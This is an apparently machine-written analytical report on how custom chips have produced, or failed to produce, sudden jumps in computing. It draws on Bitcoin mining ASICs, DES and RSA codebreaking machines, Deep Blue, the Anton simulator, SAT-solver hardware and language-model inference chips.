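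AI developers can't repeat this catch-up, because their GPUs and TPUs already use manufacturing processes at or near the leading edge. A startup that saved money by using an older manufacturing process, as ASICMiner did, would start at a disadvantage. ASICMiner overcame this because its design was so much better suited to the task than a GPU.

### How the network absorbed the speed

Faster chips did not produce more bitcoins, because the Bitcoin software adjusts the difficulty of mining to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. It does this every 2,016 blocks, or roughly every two weeks. If miners double their speed, each block soon takes twice as many guesses.

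By July 2017, mining a block took 850 billion times as many guesses as in 2009. One Antminer S9, a machine with 189 chips, was about 2 million times as fast as the network the original target was set for. Matching the full increase would have taken about 440,000 of these machines. Yet the network created only 1,800 bitcoins a day, down from 7,200 in 2009, because its rules also halve the reward about every four years.

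The difficulty adjustment turned mining into a race. The difficulty had grown by an average of 13.7% every two weeks, or about 28-fold a year, so a machine mined more than half of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months, and starting early mattered more than efficiency. The New Mexico slides give the example of the TerraMiner IV, which first shipped in January 2014. It was 30 times as fast as Avalon's first machine, but its owner could expect to wait 14 months to find one block. At the time, the reward was 25 bitcoins per block, so this came to about 0.06 bitcoins a day, compared with 15 a day for the Avalon machine earlier.

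Mining is therefore strong evidence that a custom chip can make a calculation hundreds of times cheaper. It doesn't show what people could achieve with cheaper calculation, because Bitcoin automatically makes mining harder as computing power grows. AI has no such rule, but if each gain takes ten times as much computation as the last, as in the software example, even a 400-fold fall in price would allow fewer than three more gains.

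### Currencies that tried to resist ASICs

Many Bitcoin users disliked that ASICs moved mining from home computers to a few large companies, so designers of other currencies chose calculations they hoped would be better suited to ordinary computers than to custom chips.

Litecoin, launched in October 2011, used scrypt, a function that Colin Percival had published in 2009 to protect stored passwords. Scrypt fills a table with numbers and then reads them back in an unpredictable order, so every guess needs some memory. Litecoin's designers set the table at 128 kilobytes, small enough to fit on a CPU chip. It could also fit on an ASIC. Litecoin's choice delayed ASICs by a couple of years, and companies were selling scrypt ASICs by early 2014. Bitmain's 2017 Antminer L3+ computed about 200 times as many scrypt hashes per joule as a Radeon HD 7970 graphics card.

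Ethereum went much further, requiring each guess to make many reads from a dataset that started at about a gigabyte in 2015 and kept growing, far too large to fit in a chip's own memory at the time. In 2018 Bitmain released an Ethereum ASIC, the Antminer E3, that was about as energy-efficient as a good GPU. The best machines on sale in 2022, when Ethereum gave up mining, were two or three times as energy-efficient as GPUs. Custom chips still had to make these reads, which took most of the time and energy.

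Monero's developers tried to keep ASICs out by changing its mining function as well as by making it use a lot of memory. The original function used a two-megabyte table, and in March 2018 Bitmain announced an ASIC for it. The developers altered the function the following month, which made the machines useless for Monero, and the network's hash rate fell by more than half. They planned to change it again about every six months, so that no chip would have time to pay for itself. But in February 2019 a Monero user writing as MoneroCrusher estimated that custom machines were back and supplying about 85% of the network's hashes. No company had advertised an ASIC for the new function, so someone had apparently built the chips in secret and was mining with them.

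In November 2019 Monero switched to the RandomX mining algorithm, which requires miners to run a stream of randomly generated programs. The programs use most of a CPU's abilities, including floating-point arithmetic and conditional branching, and they also use a table of about two gigabytes. A chip that runs them well therefore needs much of what a CPU contains. The Monero mining machines sold since then beat a good desktop CPU by a small multiple at most.

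| Currency | What each guess needs | Custom chip's gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | One fixed function, almost no memory | Over 400 times a GPU |
| Litecoin | One fixed function, 128 kilobytes | About 200 times a GPU |
| Ethereum | One fixed function, gigabytes | 1–3 times a GPU |
| Monero since 2019 | Random programs, 2 gigabytes | A small multiple of a CPU |

These comparisons are rough because they use chips from different years. The advantage of custom chips drops sharply between Litecoin and Ethereum, where the data for a guess no longer fits on the chip. Large language models resemble Ethereum in this respect, since the numbers that make up a leading model need far more memory than one chip can hold.

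Monero's frequent changes to its mining algorithm are also relevant to AI. The 2018 changes were small, and an ASIC maker caught up within months. RandomX lasted because it removed the fixed calculation that a chip could be built around. AI methods may change in either way. A custom chip would still be useful for a new training method that spent most of its time multiplying blocks of numbers, but a method that relied on some other operation could make the chip obsolete.

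### Pricing a codebreaking machine

Codebreakers thought about custom chips decades before Bitcoin. In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with 56-bit keys. There are about 72 million billion possible keys, and an attacker with no better method has to try them one by one. That year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published an estimate that a $20 million machine with a million custom chips could find a key in about a day.

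In January 1996 Matt Blaze, Diffie, Ronald Rivest and four other cryptographers published *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*. They worked out how long keys had to be by estimating what different attackers could afford. An attacker with nothing but spare time on ordinary computers had no realistic chance against DES. The others could buy chips:

| Attacker | Budget | Hardware | Average time to find a DES key |
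|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $400 | FPGA | 38 years |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGAs | 18 months |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | FPGAs | 19 days |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | ASICs | 3 hours |
| Big company | $10 million | ASICs | 6 minutes |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | ASICs | 12 seconds |

They estimated that an ASIC could try keys about seven times as fast as an FPGA at a twentieth of the cost, so it could try more than 100 times as many keys per second for each dollar spent. Their estimates include ASICs only for attackers with $300,000 or more, because a smaller budget couldn't cover the cost of designing one.

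The report recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 75-bit cipher has about 500,000 times as many as DES. For information that had to stay secret for 20 years, the report recommended at least 90 bits, to allow for likely improvements in chips. AI rules based on the amount of computing used could include a similar margin for hardware that doesn't exist yet.

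### The DES machine and its cheaper successor

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, built a machine to disprove US officials' assurances to the public that breaking DES was impractical. The machine cost less than $250,000, and its 1,856 custom chips together tried about 90 billion keys a second. In July 1998 it found the key in a public contest after 56 hours.

The machine was lucky to find the key after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities. An average search would have taken about four and a half days. Even that would have been much faster than the tens of thousands of volunteers' computers that together took 39 days to win a similar contest earlier that year. The machine cost about as much as a house.

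The result also shows that a working machine can perform very differently from an estimate on paper. The 1996 report had estimated that a $300,000 ASIC machine would take an average of 3 hours to find a key. The real machine cost slightly less but was more than 30 times slower. Each of its chips tried about 50 million keys a second, a quarter of what the report had assumed, and the entire design cost fell on a single machine. The estimate was still right that an ordinary organization could afford to break DES, which was what mattered to anyone using it.

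By 2006, programmable chips offered more codebreaking per dollar than custom chips had eight years earlier. Researchers at the universities of Bochum and Kiel in Germany built COPACOBANA, a machine with 120 off-the-shelf programmable chips (FPGAs), for about $10,000. It took just under nine days on average to find a DES key, about twice as long as the foundation's machine, but cost one twenty-fifth as much. Better manufacturing had more than made up for the inefficiency of FPGAs, and the machine's owners could reprogram it for other ciphers.

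A custom chip stays ahead only if somebody pays for its successors. Mining ASICs kept their lead over FPGAs because mining brought in enough money to pay for a new generation every year or so. By contrast, nobody had a reason to keep redesigning a DES chip, because the 1998 machine had already shown that DES was insecure and DES users were moving to other ciphers.

### Factoring machines that stayed on paper

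Breaking RSA, a cipher used to exchange keys and sign software, has much less in common with mining than trying DES keys does. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can work out the private key. The best published method for large keys is a long calculation in several stages, which share enormous amounts of data.

Several cryptographers nevertheless designed special machines for its most demanding stage. In 1999 Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, proposed TWINKLE, which would have used flashing lights and a light sensor to add numbers. In 2003 Shamir and Eran Tromer described TWIRL, a set of very large custom chips. They estimated that about $10 million of hardware could complete the stage for a 1024-bit key within a year, after perhaps $20 million of design work. In 2005 another group described SHARK, a more conventional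 design that would have cost nearly $200 million but relied less on chips at the limits of manufacturing.

Nobody has publicly built any of these machines at full size. A buyer would have had to spend tens of millions of dollars on a design that might not work, to break perhaps one key a year. Publishing the estimates also gave defenders time. The US standards agency told federal bodies to stop using 1024-bit keys for signatures after 2013, and most websites moved to 2048 bits. An intelligence agency might have built such a machine in secret, but there is no public evidence of one.

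### The RSA records of 2026

In September 2026, the public factoring record jumped without any custom chips. The previous record, set in 2020, was for RSA-250, an 829-bit number from an old public contest. *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020) reports that the computation took about 2,700 core-years, or the work of one processor core for 2,700 years, spread across tens of thousands of machines over a few months.

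On 3 September Eric Lu of the AI coding company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. In *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, kjfriedo reports for the Czech site Root.cz that Lu used the same method and open-source software as the 2020 team, but moved the heaviest parts of the work from CPUs to GPUs. The calculation ran for about two weeks and took about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at $414,000. Lu estimated that the longest stage cost a tenth of what it would have with the best previously public methods.

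Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number. On his page, *RSA-896* (2026), Weis gives the two primes and credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to GPUs, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that the GPUs would otherwise have been idle.

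The reference CPUs for the 2020 record had 16 cores each, so the record took the equivalent of about 170 CPU-years. Lu's took about 13 GPU-years for a harder number. Some of the difference comes from the GPUs having up to six more years of development, and the rest comes from software that used them well.

It is harder to determine how much the AI agents contributed. Scientific American at first reported that Lu had seemingly not used AI, but noted conflicting reports. Lu's technical account, published six days after the result, describes agents helping to write and optimize the GPU code, tune its settings and organize the runs. Skilled programmers could presumably have done the same work without them, but nobody had done it in public at this scale in the six years since RSA-250. The agents probably saved enough work to make the project worth attempting.

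Neither record threatens the 2048-bit keys in general use. The website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) calls the records "faster engineering, not a math break" and estimates that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder than RSA-896. Ivezic reports Weis's view that old 1024-bit keys, which TWIRL's designers targeted with a custom machine in 2003, are now vulnerable to many organizations with data centres full of GPUs, the ordinary hardware of AI. Kovacs's *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents and a group of cryptographers found two further ways in November to reduce the cost of attacking these keys.

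### When a custom chip produces a sudden jump

The two clear successes, Bitcoin mining and the DES machine, both involved a calculation that was hard to change. Replacing SHA-256 would have required the agreement of Bitcoin's users, and it would have made their own machines worthless. DES was a government standard built into bank networks and other equipment. Chip designers could therefore rely on the calculation staying the same while the chip was being made, and for long enough afterwards to justify the expense. Designers of AI chips lack this assurance because AI developers haven't committed to keeping their calculations the same.

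The calculation also has to split into a great many independent guesses that each need very little data. Ethereum mining, factoring, and most work on neural networks need too much data.

The size of the jump depends on how badly existing chips do the job. When ASICMiner started, nobody had made a chip for hashing bitcoins, and its rivals were using graphics cards meant for games. Any competent first design would have beaten them. A newcomer in AI would be competing with other specialized chips, as HashFast and CoinTerra were, unless it built its chip for a calculation that GPUs and TPUs do badly.

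Someone must also be able to profit from each additional operation. *Extreme Datacenter Specialization* (Xie, Davidson and colleagues, 2018) credits specialized data centres with order-of-magnitude improvements in cost-effectiveness, and Taylor expects companies to build ASICs whenever the total cost of running one calculation becomes large enough. AI easily meets that condition. But computing more hashes immediately earns more bitcoins, while running more AI experiments may not lead to a better model, so investors in an AI research chip would find their returns harder to predict.

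Even when all these conditions hold, the jump may surprise few people. Cryptographers published prices for a machine to break DES for 21 years before anyone built one in public. Butterfly Labs took orders seven months before the first ASIC miner reached a customer, and ASICMiner answered hundreds of questions about its plans on a public forum. The ASICs that returned to Monero are the exception. Their owners earned more by mining than they could have by selling the machines, so they had a strong reason to keep quiet. An AI developer with a chip for its own research would have a similar motive for secrecy.

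The RSA records complicate the case for custom chips. Before September 2026, GPUs were already powerful enough to factor larger numbers than anyone had published, but they lacked the software to do it. Researchers use the term "hardware overhang" for existing computing power that a new method could use immediately. After agents helped adapt the software, the record rose twice in 16 days, faster than any factory could have delivered a chip. If AI progress stalled because one calculation had become too expensive, developers would probably try improving the software first, and any gains would reduce the advantage left for a custom chip. The same agents could also make a new chip easier to adopt by making it cheaper to rewrite software for it.

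## Machines built for search, simulation and proof checking

AI research relies on computation that is less uniform than bitcoin mining. A program may have to search through possible plans, simulate a physical process or check a proof, and the result of each step often determines what it calculates next. Engineers have built specialized machines for all three. The search machine with the best public record is a chess computer.

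### Deep Blue's chess chips

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 over six games. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes the 480 custom chips that supplied most of the machine's computing power.

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and chooses the move that leads to the best score the opponent can't prevent. Programmers measure the depth of this search in plies, each a single move by one player. Looking four plies further can multiply the number of positions by a thousand.

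Each of Deep Blue's chips could do this job by itself. It generated moves with 64 small circuits laid out like a chessboard. The circuit for an occupied square sent signals along the lines its piece could attack. Other circuits then picked the most valuable piece under attack and the least valuable piece that could take it, so the chip tried the most promising captures first. To find each move, the chip worked out every possible move, which would be wasteful in software but took no extra time in a circuit. The chip also scored positions by looking for about 8,000 features, such as a rook with a clear path up the board.

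Deep Blue's custom chess chip processed a position in about ten clock cycles, while a general-purpose processor would have needed up to 40,000 instructions. The chip ran at only 24 megahertz and used about one watt, but it could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Deep Blue custom chess chip, version 2*.

Thirty ordinary processors directed the chips. In a 12-ply search, one processor examined the first four plies, all thirty examined the next four, and the chips examined the last four. The software handled less than 1% of the positions, but it could follow especially forcing sequences to about 40 plies. If all the chips had always been busy, they could have searched about a billion positions a second. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports an average of 126 million a second in the longer searches of the 1997 match and a peak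 of 330 million.

Deep Blue was the last in a line of machines that began as a student project at Carnegie Mellon University:

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 |
| ChipTest, improved | 1987 | 1 | 400,000 |
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 0.7–2 million |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million |
| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million |
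| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million |

In 1988, Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. The first version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. IBM then more than doubled the number of chips, but the team thought the machine already searched well enough, so it spent most of the time before the rematch working on how the machine scored positions.

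The fixed circuits made such changes slow. The first Deep Blue chip took three years to design and arrived in September 1995 with faults. The corrected version came back from the factory only weeks before the 1996 match. The circuits in the earlier Deep Thought 2 couldn't recognize that the players' remaining bishops stood on squares of opposite colours, which makes a draw much more likely. The team added a software patch, but it slowed the machine and caused errors in its search. For Deep Blue, Hsu made the importance of each feature of a position adjustable, and the team changed the settings between games.

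Speed was only part of the chip's advantage. While the team was testing it in early 1997, a fault cut one chip to between 7% and 14% of its normal speed, about as fast as the best commercial programs on a PC. At that speed, it played ten games against two of those programs and won them all. The chip could check every position for thousands of features because its circuits did so in parallel. A PC program that checked for as many would have searched far fewer positions. A custom circuit can therefore make a better method practical as well as speed up an existing one.

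### What faster search was worth

On the Elo scale, which measures chess strength from game results, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points. When the Deep Blue team planned its hardware, it assumed that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points, or about 60 for each doubling.

Later estimates are similar. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. This probably overstates the effect of hardware, because the later programs also had better software. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) attributes roughly half of the progress in chess to hardware, though the data are very noisy. It also estimates that doubling the number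 of processors adds 30 to 60 points.

The gain from more search also shrinks as programs improve. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of the chess machine Belle against each other and found that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points up to a level of 2000, and less after that. Houdini 3, a leading program of the early 2010s, gained about 300 points when it could examine 4,000 positions per move instead of 2,000, but only about 80 when it went from 2 million to 4 million.

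By the Deep Blue team's rule, the roughly 25-fold increase in speed from Deep Thought 2 to Deep Blue was worth about 280 rating points. According to Grace, chess programs improved by about 50 points a year over four decades, so this was between five and six years' worth of progress. It took six years, so custom chips kept the best chess machines improving at about the usual rate.

Deep Blue looks more like a jump when compared with PC programs. In 40 games against commercial programs, small systems using 1 to 24 of its chips performed 300 to 500 rating points better, which would put them six to ten years ahead. Hsu warned against treating this margin as a measure of real strength, because the chips kept exploiting the same few weaknesses in their opponents.

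The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in chess programs' ratings and found none worth ten or more years of normal progress. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The biggest jump, in 2008, was worth about four years of normal progress. That year, a Swedish association that tests chess programs introduced faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The association tests programs on standard hardware, so its ratings leave out Deep Blue. The finding is therefore good evidence that chess software improved smoothly, but not much evidence about custom chips.

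### How PCs overtook the chess machines

PC programs caught up with Deep Blue within about nine years. They drew matches with Kasparov and his successor as world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2002 and 2003, and in 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik by 4 points to 2 on an ordinary PC. Special hardware stayed ahead for a time. Hydra, a machine built around FPGAs, beat the leading British grandmaster Michael Adams by 5.5 points to 0.5 in 2005, but its backers soon abandoned it as PC programs improved.

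The PCs won without matching Deep Blue's speed because their programs had become much better at ignoring moves that weren't worth examining. According to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, a program on a mobile phone reached grandmaster level in 2009, and twenty years after Deep Blue, PCs still searched about a tenth as many positions a second.

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) played Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, against versions of itself that could examine fewer positions, to estimate how strong it would be on older computers. It would have reached Kasparov's level on a 486, a desktop PC processor from 1994. Compared with older PC programs, better software cut the computing needed for a given strength by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which is equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress.

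The difference from Deep Blue is larger. By Hsu's conversion, Deep Blue did the work of about 8 trillion ordinary instructions a second, while the 486 could do about 70 million, so Stockfish needed roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computing. The comparison is rough because it treats the work of a custom circuit as if it were software. Hippke also left the program's memory at its modern size. Stockfish's developers had two more decades of ideas to draw on and could test each change in thousands of games on fast computers, so probably no one could have written the program in 1994.

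Computer chess kept improving throughout this period, so Deep Blue could not have restarted stalled progress. Its chips let it beat the world champion a few years before PCs would have, and better software then made the chips unnecessary.

### Anton and the first millisecond

Simulation is harder to improve with clever software. To simulate a protein, one of the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells, a computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom slightly and repeats the process. Each step covers about 2.5 femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second. Many proteins take microseconds or milliseconds to fold or change shape, and simulating one millisecond takes about 400 billion steps.

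Each step of the simulation depends on the result of the one before, so a group of computers can't work on different steps at the same time. They can split up the atoms, but with fewer atoms each, they spend more of their time exchanging atom positions, and beyond some point adding computers no longer helps.

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, designed a supercomputer called Anton to get past that limit. Anton was running in 2008 and had 512 identical ASICs. Fixed circuits on each chip calculated the forces between pairs of atoms, and a purpose-built network passed the atoms' positions between chips with very little delay. Programmable processors on the same chips handled the parts of the calculation that researchers were more likely to change.

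Anton simulated about 16 microseconds a day for a standard test system of 23,558 atoms, completing a simulation step every 13 microseconds of real time. Ordinary computer clusters usually managed about 0.1 microseconds a day, and a highly tuned one about 0.5. A one-millisecond simulation took Anton about two months and would have taken 27 years at 0.1 microseconds a day.

The longest published simulation of this kind had covered about 10 microseconds. In 2010 the laboratory published one of just over a millisecond in *Science*. In it, the folded form of BPTI, a small, well-studied protein, moved between a few distinct shapes, more than a thousand times more slowly than it moved within each one. The paper also described another small protein folding and unfolding repeatedly in simulation, by much the same route each time. A year later the laboratory simulated the folding of 12 small proteins.

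Other simulations on Anton showed drug molecules binding to the right place on a protein, and a channel in a cell's outer membrane opening and closing as the voltage changed. This work later contributed to medicines. Relay Therapeutics, an American drug company that works with the laboratory, used long simulations to find a difference in how two nearly identical proteins move. Its cancer drug lirafugratinib, which has reached clinical trials, uses that difference to block only one of them.

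Anton is the clearest case of a custom chip removing a barrier in research. Simulations were already getting longer before 2008, so the field hadn't stalled, but Anton made them about a hundred times longer in a single generation of hardware. This let researchers watch processes that nobody had been able to simulate from start to finish.

### Getting around Anton

More than fifteen years later, ordinary computers still hadn't matched Anton's speed on a single long simulation. A high-end GPU of the mid-2020s simulates one to two microseconds of the standard test system's motion per day, about a tenth as fast as the original Anton. The laboratory also kept building new versions. It reported in 2014 that Anton 2 was 180 times as fast as any general-purpose machine on the test system, and in 2021 that Anton 3 was over 100 times as fast as any other supercomputer on a wide range of molecules.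 Few other groups have had an owner willing to pay for three generations of chips to work on one scientific problem.

Researchers without an Anton found other ways to study slow processes. Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to run thousands of short simulations, each covering part of a process, and combines them with a statistical model. In 2010, the same year as the BPTI paper, its scientists used this method to study a protein that takes about 1.5 milliseconds to fold. In 2020 the project simulated coronavirus proteins moving for a total of a tenth of a second. The method works well when researchers can piece a process together from its parts, but it can miss a rare event that none of the short simulations includes.

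AI then made some simulations unnecessary. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, presented in 2020, predicts a protein's folded shape without simulating the folding. Microsoft's BioEmu, published in 2025, predicts the range of shapes a protein moves between and can generate thousands of these shapes an hour on one GPU. It doesn't show how the protein gets from one shape to another, so it can't fully replace Anton. Its training data also included more than 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion. Faster simulation could similarly help AI in other fields by producing training data that would otherwise be impractical to generate.

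A chip designed for AI has also proved good at simulation. In 2024 researchers used a Cerebras processor, a single chip the size of a dinner plate, to simulate 800,000 atoms of metal, with one processor core for each atom. It ran 179 times as many steps per second as Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, did on the same problem. Metals are easier to simulate than proteins because each atom is affected only by its near neighbours. But the researchers didn't have to design a chip, which suggests that the next machine like Anton might not need a custom one.

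### How solvers and proof checkers work

The verifiers that AI systems learn from include satisfiability solvers and proof checkers.

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, takes a list of statements that can each be true or false and a set of rules about them. It either finds a combination that obeys every rule or shows that none exists. Suppose there are four rules about the statements A, B, C and D:

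- At least one of A and B is true.
- If A is true, so is C.
- A and C are not both true.
- If B is true, so is D.

The solver starts with a guess, say that A is true. It then works out what follows, a stage called propagation. The second rule makes C true, but the third makes C false, which is a contradiction. The solver undoes the guess and adds a new rule, that A is false, so that it never repeats the mistake. Now the first rule makes B true and the fourth makes D true. C can be either true or false, so the problem is solved.

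Real problems can have millions of rules. To look for a bug in a program, engineers write rules that only a faulty run could satisfy. If the solver finds a combination that satisfies them, it has found a bug. To show that there is no bug of that kind, the solver has to rule out every combination, which can take far longer.

A proof checker has less searching to do, because someone else supplies the proof. Mathematicians and AI systems both write proofs for Lean, a widely used checker. The author usually writes a series of short commands, which Lean expands into a complete proof with every step spelled out. A small program called the kernel then checks the steps one at a time. If a step applies a theorem about even numbers, for example, the kernel checks that an earlier step proved the number is even. The theorem's condition and the earlier result may be written differently, so the kernel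 replaces terms with their definitions until the two match. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

Both programs do very little arithmetic. They mostly follow pointers, which are the memory addresses of the data they need next. In a SAT solver, each new conclusion points to the rules it affects, and those rules may lead to more conclusions elsewhere in memory. In Lean, comparing two statements may take a single lookup or millions of replacements, and the kernel can't predict which. As in Ethereum mining, a custom chip would spend much of its time waiting for data that didn't fit on it. *A Novel Integrated Parallel Accelerator for an Irregular Killer App* (Song, Franklin and Vishkin, 2025) treats SAT solving as a leading example of the irregular work that has gained little from parallel hardware.

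No one seems to have published a custom chip for Lean. An AI developer may not need one, since separate proofs don't depend on each other and thousands of ordinary processor cores can check them at the same time. How much a faster checker would help also depends on how much of the developer's computing goes to checking.

### Custom circuits for SAT solving

Engineers have tried for decades to build hardware for SAT solving. Some configured an FPGA to match the rules of one problem, which made the search fast but meant building a new circuit for each problem. On one small test, such a circuit was nearly seven times as fast as MiniSat, a well-known software solver. But preparing the circuit took 50 seconds, and MiniSat solved the problem in under 0.064 seconds.

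*A Practical Reconfigurable Hardware Accelerator for Boolean Satisfiability Solvers* (2007) describes an FPGA design that avoids this delay because it can load a new problem in milliseconds. The design speeds up only propagation, by 3.7 to 38.6 times in simulation, and leaves the rest to software. Propagation often takes about 80% of a solver's time, and in those cases the whole solver would run only 2.4 to 4.5 times as fast.

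Memory was the next obstacle. The design could handle tens of thousands of rules on one FPGA, but industrial problems can be far bigger. Haller and Singh (2010) point out in *Relieving Capacity Limits on FPGA-Based SAT-Solvers* that earlier designs had relied on the chip's own memory, which is too small for real problems. They proposed keeping the data in separate memory chips, which are slower to read.

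More recent designs perform the logic inside the memory, so little data has to move. *Accelerating Hybrid XOR-CNF Boolean Satisfiability Problems Natively with In-Memory Computing* (2025) compares several of these accelerators on random problems with only 20 or 50 variables, which an ordinary computer solves almost instantly. Another design is about 300 times as fast as a system that repeatedly relies on a CPU to help make its decisions, but that baseline is much slower than good software. None of these results shows a custom chip beating the best software on large practical problems.

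Software has kept changing as well. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran old and new solvers on old and new computers, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the solvers completed.

| | PC from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996–2003 | 37–73 | 71–93 |
| Three solvers from 2016–2019 | 77–106 | 188–195 |

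Over twenty years, better software helped at least as much as better hardware. The oldest solver solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one. A custom chip that ran the methods of 1996 a hundred times faster might have been obsolete within a few years.

### GPU solvers in 2025 and 2026

The most promising recent results come from GPUs, which were long a poor fit for SAT solving. *TurboSAT* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an Nvidia project, adapts the problem to the chip by writing the rules as one large table of zeros and ones and thousands of complete guesses as another. Multiplying the two tables shows how well every guess satisfies every rule. The GPU then adjusts the guesses much as it would train a neural network.

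When a guess satisfies more than 99% of the rules, the system keeps the few values with the highest confidence and passes them to ordinary solvers on a CPU, which work out the rest. With one GPU and 100 CPU threads, the system was up to 200 times as fast as a leading CPU solver. That figure covers only problems that have a solution, and the method can't show that a problem has none.

*GaloisSAT* (Kim, Portner and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to problems without a solution. A GPU picks out the least certain values, and CPU threads work through every combination of them. In tests against the best software, the system was 8.4 times as fast on problems with a solution but only 1.3 times as fast on those without. The researchers had sorted the problems into these two groups beforehand. Someone who didn't know which kind they had would need to run both methods side by side, with fewer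 threads for each.

Of these cases, SAT solving may be the closest to a plateau. Kim and colleagues calculate that the winner of the 2025 SAT Competition was only about twice as good as the 2006 winner. This understates the progress, because the competition counts any unsolved problem as 10,000 seconds, even if the solver would have needed years. Still, an eightfold gain on one class of problem is large by the field's recent standards.

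Such solvers can also spread their work over many chips. Christopher and Gretton (2026) report in *Accelerated Fourier SAT* that their GPU solver tests almost twice as many guesses with twice as many accelerators, though this doesn't guarantee that it finds a solution sooner.

All three projects use software that makes logic problems more closely resemble neural networks, so they benefit from chips that AI developers already own. A custom SAT chip would now have to beat a GPU at the kind of calculation GPUs do best, or rule out every combination faster. Ruling out combinations faster would be more valuable to a developer who wants to be sure that a program has no bugs, but the hardware has helped least with that task.

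## Chips built to run language models

At least six companies make or are designing chips to run language models, but nobody seems to have built a custom chip for proof checking. The language-model chips can be used to test the claim's second premise, that a custom chip can cut the price of a key computation by a large factor compared with the AI chips already in use. Published gains over Nvidia's GPUs range from 1.5 times to more than 100 times, and much of that range comes from the companies measuring different things.

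### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model processes the prompt in a phase called prefill, then generates its answer one token at a time in a phase called decode. In both phases, the chip multiplies data by the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

In prefill, the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can fetch a block of weights from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens before fetching the next block. Its speed depends mainly on how fast it does arithmetic. In decode, the model can't start on a token until it has generated the one before. When the chip serves one user, it has to fetch every weight it needs, use it once, and fetch it again for the next token. The arithmetic circuits are idle for most of that time, so speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver each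 second.

This puts a ceiling on how fast a chip can write for one user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights used for each token

Speculative decoding, a software technique, can partly overcome the limit by having a small model draft several tokens and the large model check them all at once.

In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, calculate the maximum speed of GLM-5, an open Chinese model. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token. At 4 bits each, the ones it uses take up about 21 gigabytes, which the server must read for every token. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs can read 64 terabytes a second, enough for about 3,000 tokens a second. The best result with conventional software was 256 tokens a second.

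GPUs run language models more slowly than they could, mostly because of delays. A GPU runs a model as thousands of small programs, and it loses a little time starting each one, waiting for the other GPUs, and waiting for the first data to arrive from memory. Each generation of GPUs has two to three times the memory bandwidth of the last, but the wait for the first data hasn't become shorter.

### Speed for one user and total output

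A chip can make better use of its memory by serving many users at once. In this technique, called batching, the chip fetches a block of weights and uses it for every user's next token before fetching another block. The chip generates far more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for each token.

Processing many users' requests together in a large batch makes each token cheaper but slows each user's answer. In one test by Shan and colleagues, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Answers arrived about ten times as fast, but each token cost about thirty times as much.

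Batching has limits. For each conversation, the system stores intermediate results about the text so far in a KV cache. Each user's cache is different, so the chip can't share cache reads across users, and the amount it has to read grows as the conversation gets longer.

The company in the software example wants thousands of candidate programs and can generate them in large batches, so it cares most about total output per dollar. Speed for one user matters more when each step must wait for the previous one, such as when an AI agent works through a long task. Most of the very high speeds reported for new chips are speeds for one user.

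### The first TPU

Google began using its first TPU in its data centres in 2015. The chip had a grid of 65,536 small multipliers that passed numbers from neighbour to neighbour, so the chip could read a number once and use it many times. It could run trained neural networks but not train them. Google's engineers reported in 2017 that the TPU ran the company's networks 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of its day, and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt.

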